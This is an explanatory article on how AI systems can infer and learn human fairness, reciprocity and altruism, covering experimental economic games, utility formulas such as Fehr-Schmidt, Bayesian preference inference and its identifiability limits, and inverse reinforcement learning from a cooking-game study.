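# How AI systems can learn human-like fairness, reciprocity and altruism

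## What fairness, reciprocity and altruism mean, and how they are measured

Prosocial preferences are tendencies to give weight to other people's outcomes, or to fair treatment, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Altruism, fairness and reciprocity are the best-studied kinds. Economists and psychologists measure them mostly by having people play short games for real money. AI researchers use the same games to test whether a machine can learn such preferences from people.

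The simplest of these games has a single move. An experimenter hands a woman £10 and tells her she may pass any part of it to a stranger in another room. The stranger has no say, and the two will never meet. The woman passes £3.

If she had cared only about her own money, she would have kept all of it. Several other motives could explain her gift. One is altruism, which means she places positive weight on the stranger's payoff and expects nothing back. Another is inequity aversion, a dislike of gaps between payoffs. Economists call the dislike of being behind envy and the dislike of being ahead guilt. She started £10 ahead, so guilt is the form that applies to her. Altruism and guilt lead to the same gift here, but they would lead to different choices if the stranger already had £50. An altruist would still see some good in giving him £3, while a person who only wanted to shrink her own lead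 would have no reason to give, because she would already be behind.

Reciprocity means answering kind acts with kindness and unkind acts with retaliation or refusal. The stranger has done nothing to her yet, so reciprocity can explain little of her giving in this game. Reputation is a more selfish motive, where she gives because somebody may hear of it and treat her better later. Anonymity should rule that out, but the experimenter can usually still see her choice. In experiments in the 1990s, Hoffman and colleagues hid the choice from the experimenter as well, and giving fell by about half. But reputation can't explain all giving. When Bohnet and Frey let givers see the recipients and learn a little about them, while the recipients could not identify the givers, the average gift rose to 52%.

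Finally, she may be following a norm. She thinks people ought to share equally here, and it bothers her to fall too far short. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured such norms with a procedure that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate each possible split of £10 is, and they earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. This gives them a reason to report what most people think rather than what they would like themselves. In the dictator game the norm is usually an equal split, though it can shift if the giver had to work for the money.

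### Five games and what people do in them

In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred such experiments. Dictators gave about 28% of the money on average, and 36% of them gave nothing. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust with one important exception: people give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the recipient. This is hard to explain if people care only about who ends up with how much, because an option that a giver doesn't use changes nobody's payoff. A norm could explain it, if the chance to take makes a small gift seem decent enough.

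In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, collected 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4%, with 16.2% of offers refused. Tisserand, in *Ultimatum game*, found an average offer of 42.3% in a later and larger collection. Proposers probably offer this much both because they value fairness and because they fear refusal. The dictator game removes that fear, so the 12-point gap between its 28% average and the ultimatum game's 40% is a rough measure of the fear's effect, since the two averages come from different experiments. Mean offers also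 vary widely between studies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and one of 51% among 11 in Japan. When more money is at stake, proposers offer nearly the same share, but responders refuse less often.

The trust game adds a way to repay. A sender decides how much of $10 to pass to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A purely selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing. In the original experiment, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, 30 of 32 senders sent something, and the average was $5.16, as Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) recounts. The amount returned bears on reciprocity. The amount sent reflects both altruism and how much the sender expects to get back. In *Trust games* (2011), Johnson and Mislin gathered 162 replications with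 more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends partly on whether the partner is simulated.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. If four people play and the pot is doubled, each £1 that a member puts in returns £2 to the group, of which she gets 50p. A selfish member therefore contributes nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. People do contribute, and *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) lists these contributions, which Ledyard surveyed in 1995, among the standard findings that pure self-interest cannot explain.

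The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version of the same problem. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs define the game: T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector). The standard case here has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

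| Your payoff, other's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. A selfish player therefore defects, and two selfish players get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

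Human cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas averaged 47.4% in Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies, but it ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular version. Cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs. Mengel (2015), in *Risk and Temptation*, defined a dilemma's risk as the percentage that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and its temptation as the percentage that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Across 96 studies, Mengel (2018) found that risk best explains how cooperation varies among games that people play once. In the standard game, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 points instead of 1, a loss of 100%, which should discourage cooperation. But mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, compared with 1 for mutual defection, and Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation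 in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found in experiments with 1,993 participants that cooperation rises with this gain. Assuming that people cooperate 47% of the time with these payoffs would be unwise without running the experiment.

### Writing the motives as formulas

A utility function is a formula that gives a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The most cited one for fairness comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999). For two people, where x is one's own payoff and y is the other person's, it is:

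U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The first term is a person's own money. Alpha (α) is the penalty for each pound she is behind, and beta (β) is the penalty for each pound she is ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time, because nobody is both ahead and behind. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead.

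In an ultimatum game over £10, a responder with α = 0.5 refuses an offer of £2 but accepts £3. The £2 offer leaves her £6 behind the proposer, so accepting it is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, while refusing is worth 0 because both get nothing. The £3 offer leaves her £4 behind and is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Her threshold is £2.50, or 25% of the total. In general, a responder refuses any share below α / (1 + 2α), which approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so she accepts an equal split however envious she is.

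As long as a dictator has more than the recipient, only β affects her choice. Each £1 she gives costs her £1 and narrows the gap by £2, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 0.5, she gains by giving until the split is equal, but giving more would leave her behind and make her worse off. If β is below 0.5, she keeps everything.

Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β to fit earlier ultimatum experiments. They set α at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%. With these values, 70% of responders would refuse an offer of 20% of the pie, 40% would refuse an offer of 30%, and 10% would refuse an offer of 40%. They set β at 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. Only the last group would give anything as dictators, and each of them would give half, so the average gift would be 20%. This is fairly close to the 28% that real dictators give. But the formula can't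 explain the woman who passed £3 out of £10, because it predicts that everyone gives half or nothing (a person with β at exactly 0.5 doesn't care which).

One of two possible repairs is to add squared terms, so that large gaps hurt more than proportionally, as Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest did in 2008. The other is the norm-following utility that Niszczota and Antoniou take from Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in which a person loses γ × (c* − c)² for behaving at level c when the norm is the higher level c*. If the pie is 1 and the norm is to give half, the best gift is 0.5 − 1/(2γ), for any γ above 1. A γ of 2.5 gives 0.3, the woman's £3. A purely squared guilt term with a coefficient of 0.625 gives the same answer. The two formulas coincide for every gift up to half, because the gap between the players is always twice the distance from an equal split. No number of ordinary dictator games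 could show which of the two motives she has, and the same problem arises whenever a person or machine tries to infer motives from choices.

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean β of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). A responder with the mean α refuses offers below about 24%. The estimates vary widely, and 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative, meaning no envy. Estimates of α were larger when people played against each other than when they made decisions alone, while estimates of β were smaller. A value measured in one kind of task may therefore not apply to another, even among people.

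The altruistic utility is simpler:

U = x + w × y

Here w is the weight on the other person's payoff. A selfish person has w = 0, and a person with w = 1 cares about the other as much as about herself. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) modelled people's choices between randomly drawn pairs of payoffs, using a more elaborate function with separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt. Most people put reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which would be a w of roughly 0.11 in the simple formula. A person with that weight and no other social motive gives nothing in the dictator game, since giving £1 to a stranger is worth only 11p to her. She would give if the experimenter multiplied each pound by ten.

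An altruist also never refuses an ultimatum offer, because refusing destroys both her own money and the proposer's, and she values both. Explaining the refusals in ultimatum experiments therefore requires envy, reciprocity, or a norm about what people should put up with.

Altruism and inequity aversion also lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so an altruist cooperates if w is above one third, whether or not she expects the other player to cooperate. An inequity-averse player's choice depends on that expectation. Against a cooperator, she gets 3 from cooperating and 4 − 4β from defecting, so she cooperates if β is above 0.25. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −4α and defecting is worth 1, so she always defects. If β is above 0.25, she is therefore a conditional cooperator, and she has to guess what the other player will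 do. With the mean α and β from Nunnari and Pozzi, she cooperates only if she is about 90% sure that the other player will.

Neither formula includes reciprocity, because both depend only on final payoffs and not on how they came about. The usual fix is to raise the weight on the other person after a kind act and lower it, possibly below zero, after an unkind one. Nunnari and Pozzi describe versions of this by Morishima and colleagues (2012) and by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019). A responder who feels insulted by an offer of £2 out of £10 refuses it once her w falls below −0.25, because hurting the proposer is then worth more to her than the £2. An envious responder with α above one third refuses the same offer without bearing a grudge. She would refuse it even if a coin toss had picked the split, whereas the insulted responder would presumably then accept.

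### Acting, predicting and preferring

Describing how machines play these games requires a few terms. A reward function is a formula that scores states or actions, and a learning agent acts to raise its total score. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further on instructions and human feedback.

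An AI system can act prosocially, predict prosocial acts or have a prosocial preference, and these are different things. Acting prosocially requires only a certain behaviour, such as giving half, so even a program with the single line "give half" can do it.

Predicting someone's choice accurately doesn't require sharing their preferences. A base model completing a story about a woman with £10 can correctly predict how much she gives a stranger without itself putting any weight on the stranger's payoff. People's own preferences can also differ from those they expect in others. Stanley and colleagues had participants alternate between making their own choices and predicting other people's. In their own choices, participants disliked being ahead more than being behind, but they initially expected others to dislike being behind more.

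For AI, a prosocial preference is a disposition to act prosocially and to keep doing so, in the right amounts, when the situation changes. The system need not feel anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* that a model may make an altruistic choice because it has learned a general pattern for social decisions, or merely because it responds to cues in that one setting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small post-trained model they studied, gave away 46.4% on average as dictator, well above the human average of 28%. That result alone doesn't show which explanation applies, and the model gave only 22.1% when the prompt assigned it a selfish persona.

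Changing the payoffs is more informative. Suppose an agent cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma because it has an altruistic weight of 0.4. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives the other player 3, which the agent values at 1.2. If the other player would gain only 2, the agent would value that at 0.8, less than the cost, and should stop cooperating. Renaming the moves, or putting the same choice into a story about two farmers sharing a well, should not change what it does. An agent that has only learned that "cooperate" is the approved answer will tend to get both kinds of change wrong.

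## Inferring social preferences from choices

An AI system can avoid this mistake by learning the weights behind people's choices rather than the choices themselves. If it learned that a woman's altruistic weight w was 0.4, it could predict her choices at payoffs it had never seen. Nobody can observe w directly, so the system has to infer it from what she does.

The standard method is Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with beliefs about a person and revises them after each choice. The observer first needs a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of w before the person has chosen anything. Next comes a rule that links weights to choices. People don't always pick the option they value more, so researchers often use a softmax rule, which makes the better option only more likely. For options A and B:

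P(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

Here τ is the temperature. When it is near zero, the person almost always picks the option with the higher utility, and when it is very high, she is about equally likely to pick either. After each choice, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability that a person with that w would have made that choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

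Suppose that w is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 and that the temperature is 1. The woman chooses (4, 4) over (5, 1), where the first number is her own payoff and the second is a stranger's.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Utility of (4, 4) | 4 | 6 |
| Utility of (5, 1) | 5 | 5.5 |
| Probability of choosing (4, 4) | 27% | 62% |
| Probability after she chooses (4, 4) | 30% | 70% |

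One choice is modest evidence, because a selfish person would also choose (4, 4) about a quarter of the time. If she chooses (4, 4) again, the probability that w is 0.5 rises to 84%, but if she takes (5, 1), it falls to 54%. At a temperature of 3, her first choice would have raised the probability only to 56%, because choices are more random at higher temperatures and so give weaker evidence. A choice between (5, 2) and (4, 2) would give no evidence about w at any temperature, because the stranger gets 2 either way.

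In real applications, w can take many values, and the observer estimates several other weights at the same time. Stanley and colleagues checked that the method still works by simulating 945 pairs of artificial choosers and observers. After 24 choices, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values, and at 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic choosers.

### When different motives predict the same choices

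Preferences are identifiable if researchers can use the data to distinguish them from other preferences. In some common experiments they can't, so collecting more choices doesn't always help.

Suppose a man splits 10 units with a stranger and always keeps at least half. If he keeps x and is an altruist with w = 0.6, he values the split at x + 0.6 × (10 − x), which equals 6 + 0.4x. If he has no altruism but has a guilt weight β of 0.3 (the penalty for being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula), he values it at x − 0.3 × (2x − 10), which equals 3 + 0.4x. The two utilities differ by 3 for every split. The softmax rule depends only on the differences between options, so the 3 cancels and every choice has the same probability under both motives. Observing more of these splits therefore wouldn't reveal which motive he has. The same happens whenever β is half of w.

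A choice between (5, 5) and (5, 9) can distinguish an altruist from someone averse to inequity. The altruist values these options at 8 and 10.4, so he takes (5, 9) 92% of the time at a temperature of 1. Someone who feels only guilt about being ahead has no reason to prefer either option, because he is never ahead. But if he also dislikes being behind, with an envy weight α of 0.5, he values (5, 9) at only 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and takes it 12% of the time. An observer who began with even odds and saw a person take (5, 5) would be 91% sure that the person was averse to inequity rather than altruistic.

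That assumes these are the only two possibilities. A spiteful man, with a negative w, would also take (5, 5). To tell him from the inequity-averse man, the observer could offer a choice between (9, 1) and (9, 4). The inequity-averse man would choose (9, 4) to narrow his lead, and the spiteful man would choose (9, 1). Each new motive the observer considers may need a new kind of choice to test it.

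Some ambiguities remain whatever the payoffs. If a person enjoys being ahead exactly as much as she dislikes being behind, her utility gains a term c × (x − y). Adding this to x + w × y gives (1 + c) × x + (w − c) × y, which is also the utility of someone who never compares herself with others but puts more weight on herself and less on them. Doubling every weight and the temperature also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios of the weights to the temperature. The observer therefore can't tell a person who cares a lot about the payoffs and chooses erratically from one who cares a little and chooses carefully.

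### An experiment with randomised payoffs

Stanley and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate these motives. In groups of four to eight, 73 undergraduates took turns choosing between two allocations and predicting what someone else would choose. A computer drew each payoff at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Each student gave about 120 responses and had eight seconds for each.

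Their account of how people make such predictions, the Utility Bayesian Model, is the procedure described above with several weights instead of one. They first tested it on 83 other people, who predicted the choices of four programmed characters: one utilitarian, one selfish, one competitive and one that lowered its own payoff. The researchers scored each account by how badly it fitted people's predictions, so lower is better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811, a version whose beliefs never changed scored 10,684, and random guessing scored 13,272. They also tried more than 15,000 versions in which the observer sorts others into a few types, and the best scored about 8,470. People seem to place each other on a scale of generosity rather than sort each other into good and bad.

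The researchers then fitted 526 candidate utility functions to the 73 students' responses and compared them using BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. The best-scoring function has seven parameters: weights for one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt, plus three exponents that let large amounts count for more or less than proportionally. Removing altruism worsened the score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by about 233. Researchers usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. Fehr and Schmidt's formula ranked 292nd. When the researchers allowed two functions instead of one, the second fitted 37 of the 73 students better. It measures payoffs as gains and losses around the middle value of 3.

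The nine-to-one ratio between people's weights on their own payoff and on a stranger's deserves less confidence than the other results. It is an average over only 30 choosers, because the researchers excluded people with a negative weight on either payoff, and a few people with tiny altruistic weights can raise such an average a lot. Among the same 30, the weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined, which is closer to three to one. The two weights also apply to payoffs raised to different powers, so neither ratio carries over exactly to the simple formula. Across all 73 choosers, the mean altruistic weight was 0.047 with a standard deviation of 0.265, which is too small to distinguish clearly from zero in a group of that size.

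The mean is this low partly because a third of choosers had a negative altruistic weight, and so preferred the other person to get less. About 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues argue that antisocial preferences are more common than earlier studies suggested because earlier formulas could not represent them. This may be right, but the students had little to lose by being spiteful, because they received course credit rather than pay. They could also meet the same person again, so some may have hurt the other person to discipline them. Each student made only about 60 choices, so some people whose true weight is near zero will get negative estimates by chance.

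The result for guilt looks stronger. Choosers had a mean guilt weight of 0.256 and a mean envy weight of 0.015, and 68% had more guilt than envy. This reverses the order that Fehr and Schmidt assumed and that Nunnari and Pozzi found on average across earlier studies. Stanley and colleagues suggest the earlier order is partly an artefact, because many studies used fixed sums and left altruism out of the formula. But by the arithmetic above, leaving out altruism should exaggerate guilt, at least for altruists. In fixed-sum games, an altruist with w = 0.6 looks like someone with a guilt weight of 0.3 and an envy weight of −0.3. A better explanation may be that many earlier estimates came from games like the ultimatum game, where people who refuse an offer may be angry rather than envious. Recipients in a dictator game do nothing that could make anyone angry.

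Stanley and colleagues interpret the guilt they measured as conditional altruism, meaning a willingness to raise others up to one's own level but no further. An AI system that learned only a small, unconditional w from such people would rarely help anyone. If it also learned the guilt weight, it would often help people who had less than it did.

### Learning about one person from many

An observer who starts from scratch with each new person wastes most of what earlier people have revealed. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed an account of how children avoid this. A child sees a few adults make a few decisions about particular people, and from these she learns how to treat people she has never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that she couldn't do this merely by copying, so she must infer how much weight the adults put on general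 principles for valuing other people, such as kinship or group membership, which she can then apply to anyone.

Their account has three components. The first is a recursive utility function, in which one person's utility depends on other people's utilities, not just their payoffs. Suppose a mother puts a weight of 0.5 on her son's utility, and he puts 0.5 on his friend's. The mother then puts 0.25 on the friend's payoff even if she has no direct interest in the friend, because the friend's troubles upset her son.

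The second component is hierarchical inference, in which the learner estimates the weights of individuals and the distribution of weights in their group at the same time. What she learns about the group becomes her prior for the next person she meets. Suppose she has learned that people in her village have an average w of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She sees a neighbour make a few choices which, taken alone, suggest a w of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, her best estimate for the neighbour is 0.38, because somebody so generous would be rare in this village. If the villagers' weights had a standard deviation of 0.4, she would estimate 0.62 from the same choices.

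In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested hierarchical inference on data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They described each outcome by 18 abstract features, such as whether the people saved are young or are doctors. Their model gave each respondent a weight on each feature and assumed that these weights vary around a group norm. It learned from a respondent's first eight decisions, then predicted the remaining five. Its accuracy rose as the group grew from 4 respondents to 128, although it had no more data about each individual. When the researchers treated respondents as unrelated, a larger group made no difference to accuracy.

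The system also had the most trouble predicting the decisions that respondents took longest over, which suggests that it had learned which trade-offs people find hard. But these respondents were judging the fates of imaginary strangers and gave up nothing themselves. Someone who would spare a doctor in a hypothetical crash may still not give a doctor £3, so the experiment provides little evidence about altruism as the dictator game measures it.

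The third component of the 2017 account concerns how a learner forms her own values, as opposed to inferring other people's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards those of the people she cares about, as a child might with a parent. In internal alignment, she adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular individuals. For example, if she puts little weight on outsiders but becomes fond of one, she can resolve the conflict by valuing outsiders more in general. Internal alignment might explain how a society comes to value people whom hardly anyone valued before. External alignment alone can't, because it would tend to average out everyone's weights over the generations.

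Bayesian inference by itself only produces a good predictor of people's generosity, which could be used to exploit people as easily as to help them. If the designers want the system to be generous as well, they have to put the inferred weights into its own reward function and decide whose weights to use. Copying the average of the students in Stanley and colleagues' study would mean including the third of them who preferred strangers to get less.

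### Preferences or mistakes?

The softmax rule assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who drops this assumption can learn nothing about preferences from behaviour. In their framework, a reward function R represents a person's preferences, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and errors, turns R into a policy π that describes her actions. The observer sees the policy and wants to infer the reward function, but knows only that p(R) = π.

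Many pairs of planner and reward function satisfy this equation. A woman who gives £3 to a stranger may be a competent altruist. She may also be a spiteful person who gets every decision exactly backwards, since reversing the signs of both her utility and her temperature in the softmax rule leaves every probability unchanged. Or she may care about nothing and act by reflex. Any reward function would produce her behaviour if paired with the right planner. The proof assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so gathering more data can't solve the problem. Whatever policy an AI system then follows, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

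Much of the paper is about why preferring the simplest explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The backwards spiteful woman takes only a few more characters to describe than the competent altruist, since the program only has to reverse two signs. One of the simplest explanations of all is that she acts by reflex. The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to record which of her choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. This last claim is a conjecture supported by examples rather than a proof, and all of the results depend on using a reasonable programming language. But the point about reversed signs assumes only that reversing a sign is easy to describe, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to tell kindness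 from spite.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inferring preferences. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, they argue, so people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient. One of their suggestions is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them if the observer knew what each step meant.

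This is a good answer to the example of the backwards spiteful woman, since few people would object to an AI system assuming that people are not always wrong. It is harder to agree on assumptions about ordinary errors. Suppose a man has a w of 0.5 but fails to notice the other person's payoff half the time. He will choose the generous option, (4, 4), over (5, 1) 45% of the time. An observer who assumes a softmax rule with a temperature of 1 will infer a w of 0.26 and conclude that he is about half as altruistic as he really is.

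The observer could allow for inattention as a separate parameter. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, estimate particular biases and preferences together in this way. But somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Stanley and colleagues found that people react more than proportionally to large gifts and large gaps, which they say may be a real preference or a result of how people direct their attention. An AI system should copy this reaction if it is a preference, but correct it if it is a lapse of attention. People don't always agree about such cases. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a standard gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

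### Why people value what they value

Even a perfectly accurate utility function might not be enough. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a utility number shows how much a person values something but not why. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu. A system that explains her behaviour by assigning a high reward to vaccination misunderstands her and cannot infer that she would also value other things that prevent flu.

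He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things she values. For example, suppose a man puts a value of 10 on getting his roof repaired next winter, and believes that helping his neighbour today will raise the chance that the neighbour helps with the roof from 20% to 70%. Helping is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him, even if he doesn't care about the neighbour at all. An observer who fits a value of w to his behaviour will conclude that he is an altruist, and will expect him to go on helping after the neighbour has sold the house and is about to leave. The students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment could have had similar motives, because they might meet again.

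One reply is that the objection applies to what this utility function leaves out, not to utility functions in general. If the function covered roofs as well as favours, and the observer modelled the man's beliefs, the prediction would be right. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues already define their utilities over welfare, which may include achievement or liberty as well as money. De Font-Reaulx's own formula also produces a single number for each outcome. He adds that the system should keep the links between the numbers, so that it can infer one value from another. He thinks this could help a system learn values that people never get to act on. Statistical predictions work in some domains, such as when Spotify guesses which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but he argues that they fail for outcomes with no precedent. For example, almost nobody has had the chance to show that they don't want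 a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can infer it from the fact that they value their health.

This seems right, but it makes the inference harder. The observer has to learn a person's beliefs as well as her weights, and the same choice can follow from different combinations of the two. De Font-Reaulx suggests that prior knowledge can help. For example, an observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies and sees him pick up a tin of them can infer that he probably thought it was tuna. De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with a formula and examples like this one, not with a working system.

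He also leaves open what an AI system should do when it finds that a value rests on a false belief, as when a man smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. Generosity can rest on false beliefs too. A woman may give every month to a charity that she wrongly believes feeds children. A system that had learned only her choices would keep paying the charity, while one that had learned why she gives would have reason to send the money elsewhere, and she might reasonably object to either.

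## Inverse reinforcement learning from people who help

The experiments described so far recorded single choices between payoffs, but everyday helping usually takes a series of actions. A cook who wants to help her neighbour has to notice that he is short of onions, pick one up, carry it across the kitchen and put it where he can reach it. Several of these steps look the same whether the onion is for him or for her own soup. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) handles such cases by using whole sequences of actions to infer a reward function that would explain them.

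As with single choices, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL ill-posed. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to choose among the explanations. Their method considers every probability distribution over sequences that matches people's average behaviour, such as how often they hold an onion. It picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. This avoids crediting people with preferences they haven't shown. In the resulting distribution, the probability of a sequence is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. This is the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, applied to whole sequences.

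### The learning loop

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network as the reward function, which lets it represent features that interact in complicated ways. Training works as a loop:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Train a policy to do well on it.
3. Work out how often that policy visits each state (a state is a snapshot of the situation, such as where a cook stands and what she holds).
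4. Compare this with how often people visited each state.
5. Raise the reward of states that people visited more often than the policy did, lower the reward of states they visited less often, and return to step 2.

The size of each correction comes from a gradient:

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_people(s) − μ_policy(s)

Here L is the log probability of people's actual behaviour under the current reward function, r(s) is the reward for state s, and the two μ terms are how often people and the policy visit that state. The algorithm passes the difference between the two μ terms back through the network as an error signal, so the rewards of similar states change as well.

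Suppose a cook who has picked up an onion can only put it in her own pot or on a bridge where her neighbour can take it, and that people put 16% of onions on the bridge. With a step size of 1, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Reward for bridge | Reward for pot | Policy's share on the bridge | People's share minus policy's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.34 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.34 | 34% | −0.18 |
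| 3 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 26% | −0.10 |
| Final | −0.83 | 0.83 | 16% | 0 |

The loop settles when the pot is worth 1.66 more than the bridge. With these numbers, an agent that always took the higher reward would never share, because the 16% comes entirely from the randomness of the softmax rule. A better reward function would depend on the circumstances. If people share when their own pot is full and cook otherwise, a network can learn this, but only if it receives the state of the pot as an input.

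### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this loop to learn generosity from people playing a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen. In each 60-second round, a cook earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver, and each soup takes three onions. The left cook's onions are close to the stove, while the right cook has to walk much further. The left cook can put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, which helps the right cook but takes time away from making their own soup.

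The researchers recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found Latinos in the US to be more collectivistic on average. Everyone first played the left cook. Participants didn't know that the right cook was a bot, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In this first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

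In the second round, participants moved to the right side. Half of them, chosen at random, played with a bot that shared its onions, and the other half played with one that never did. When everyone returned to the left side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round, while the others' sharing hardly changed. This looks like reciprocity, although the helpful bot may also have taught people that sharing was normal in this game.

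The AI could not learn that pattern because Oliveira and colleagues trained it only on the first round. They cut the data into 2,958 traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she dropped it on the bridge or in her own pot. Of these, 476 ended on the bridge. They then trained four reward functions, one each on the Latino participants' traces, the White participants' traces, sharing alone and cooking alone.

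Each reward function is a small neural network with 18 inputs. Six give the cook's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four give the direction the cook faces, and four give its place on the shortest path to the stove while it carries an onion. The last four are yes-or-no inputs for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, and whether each cook holds an onion. None of the inputs records what the other cook did earlier, so the trained AI would be as generous to a partner who never shares as to one who always does.

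To compare the four, the researchers used a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward along sharing traces / average reward along cooking traces

As the researchers expected, the AI trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the AI that learned from Latino participants, the AI that learned from White participants and the AI trained only on cooking. The cooking-only AI still scored above zero because sharing and cooking involve some of the same states, such as holding an onion. The ratio measures how rewarding sharing is under the learned function rather than how many onions the AI shares. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers work, the AI that learned from Latino participants also gave away more onions.

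The learned rewards are fairly easy to inspect. Both groups' functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The function learned from Latino participants gave a higher reward than the one learned from White participants for an onion on the bridge and for the other cook holding an onion.

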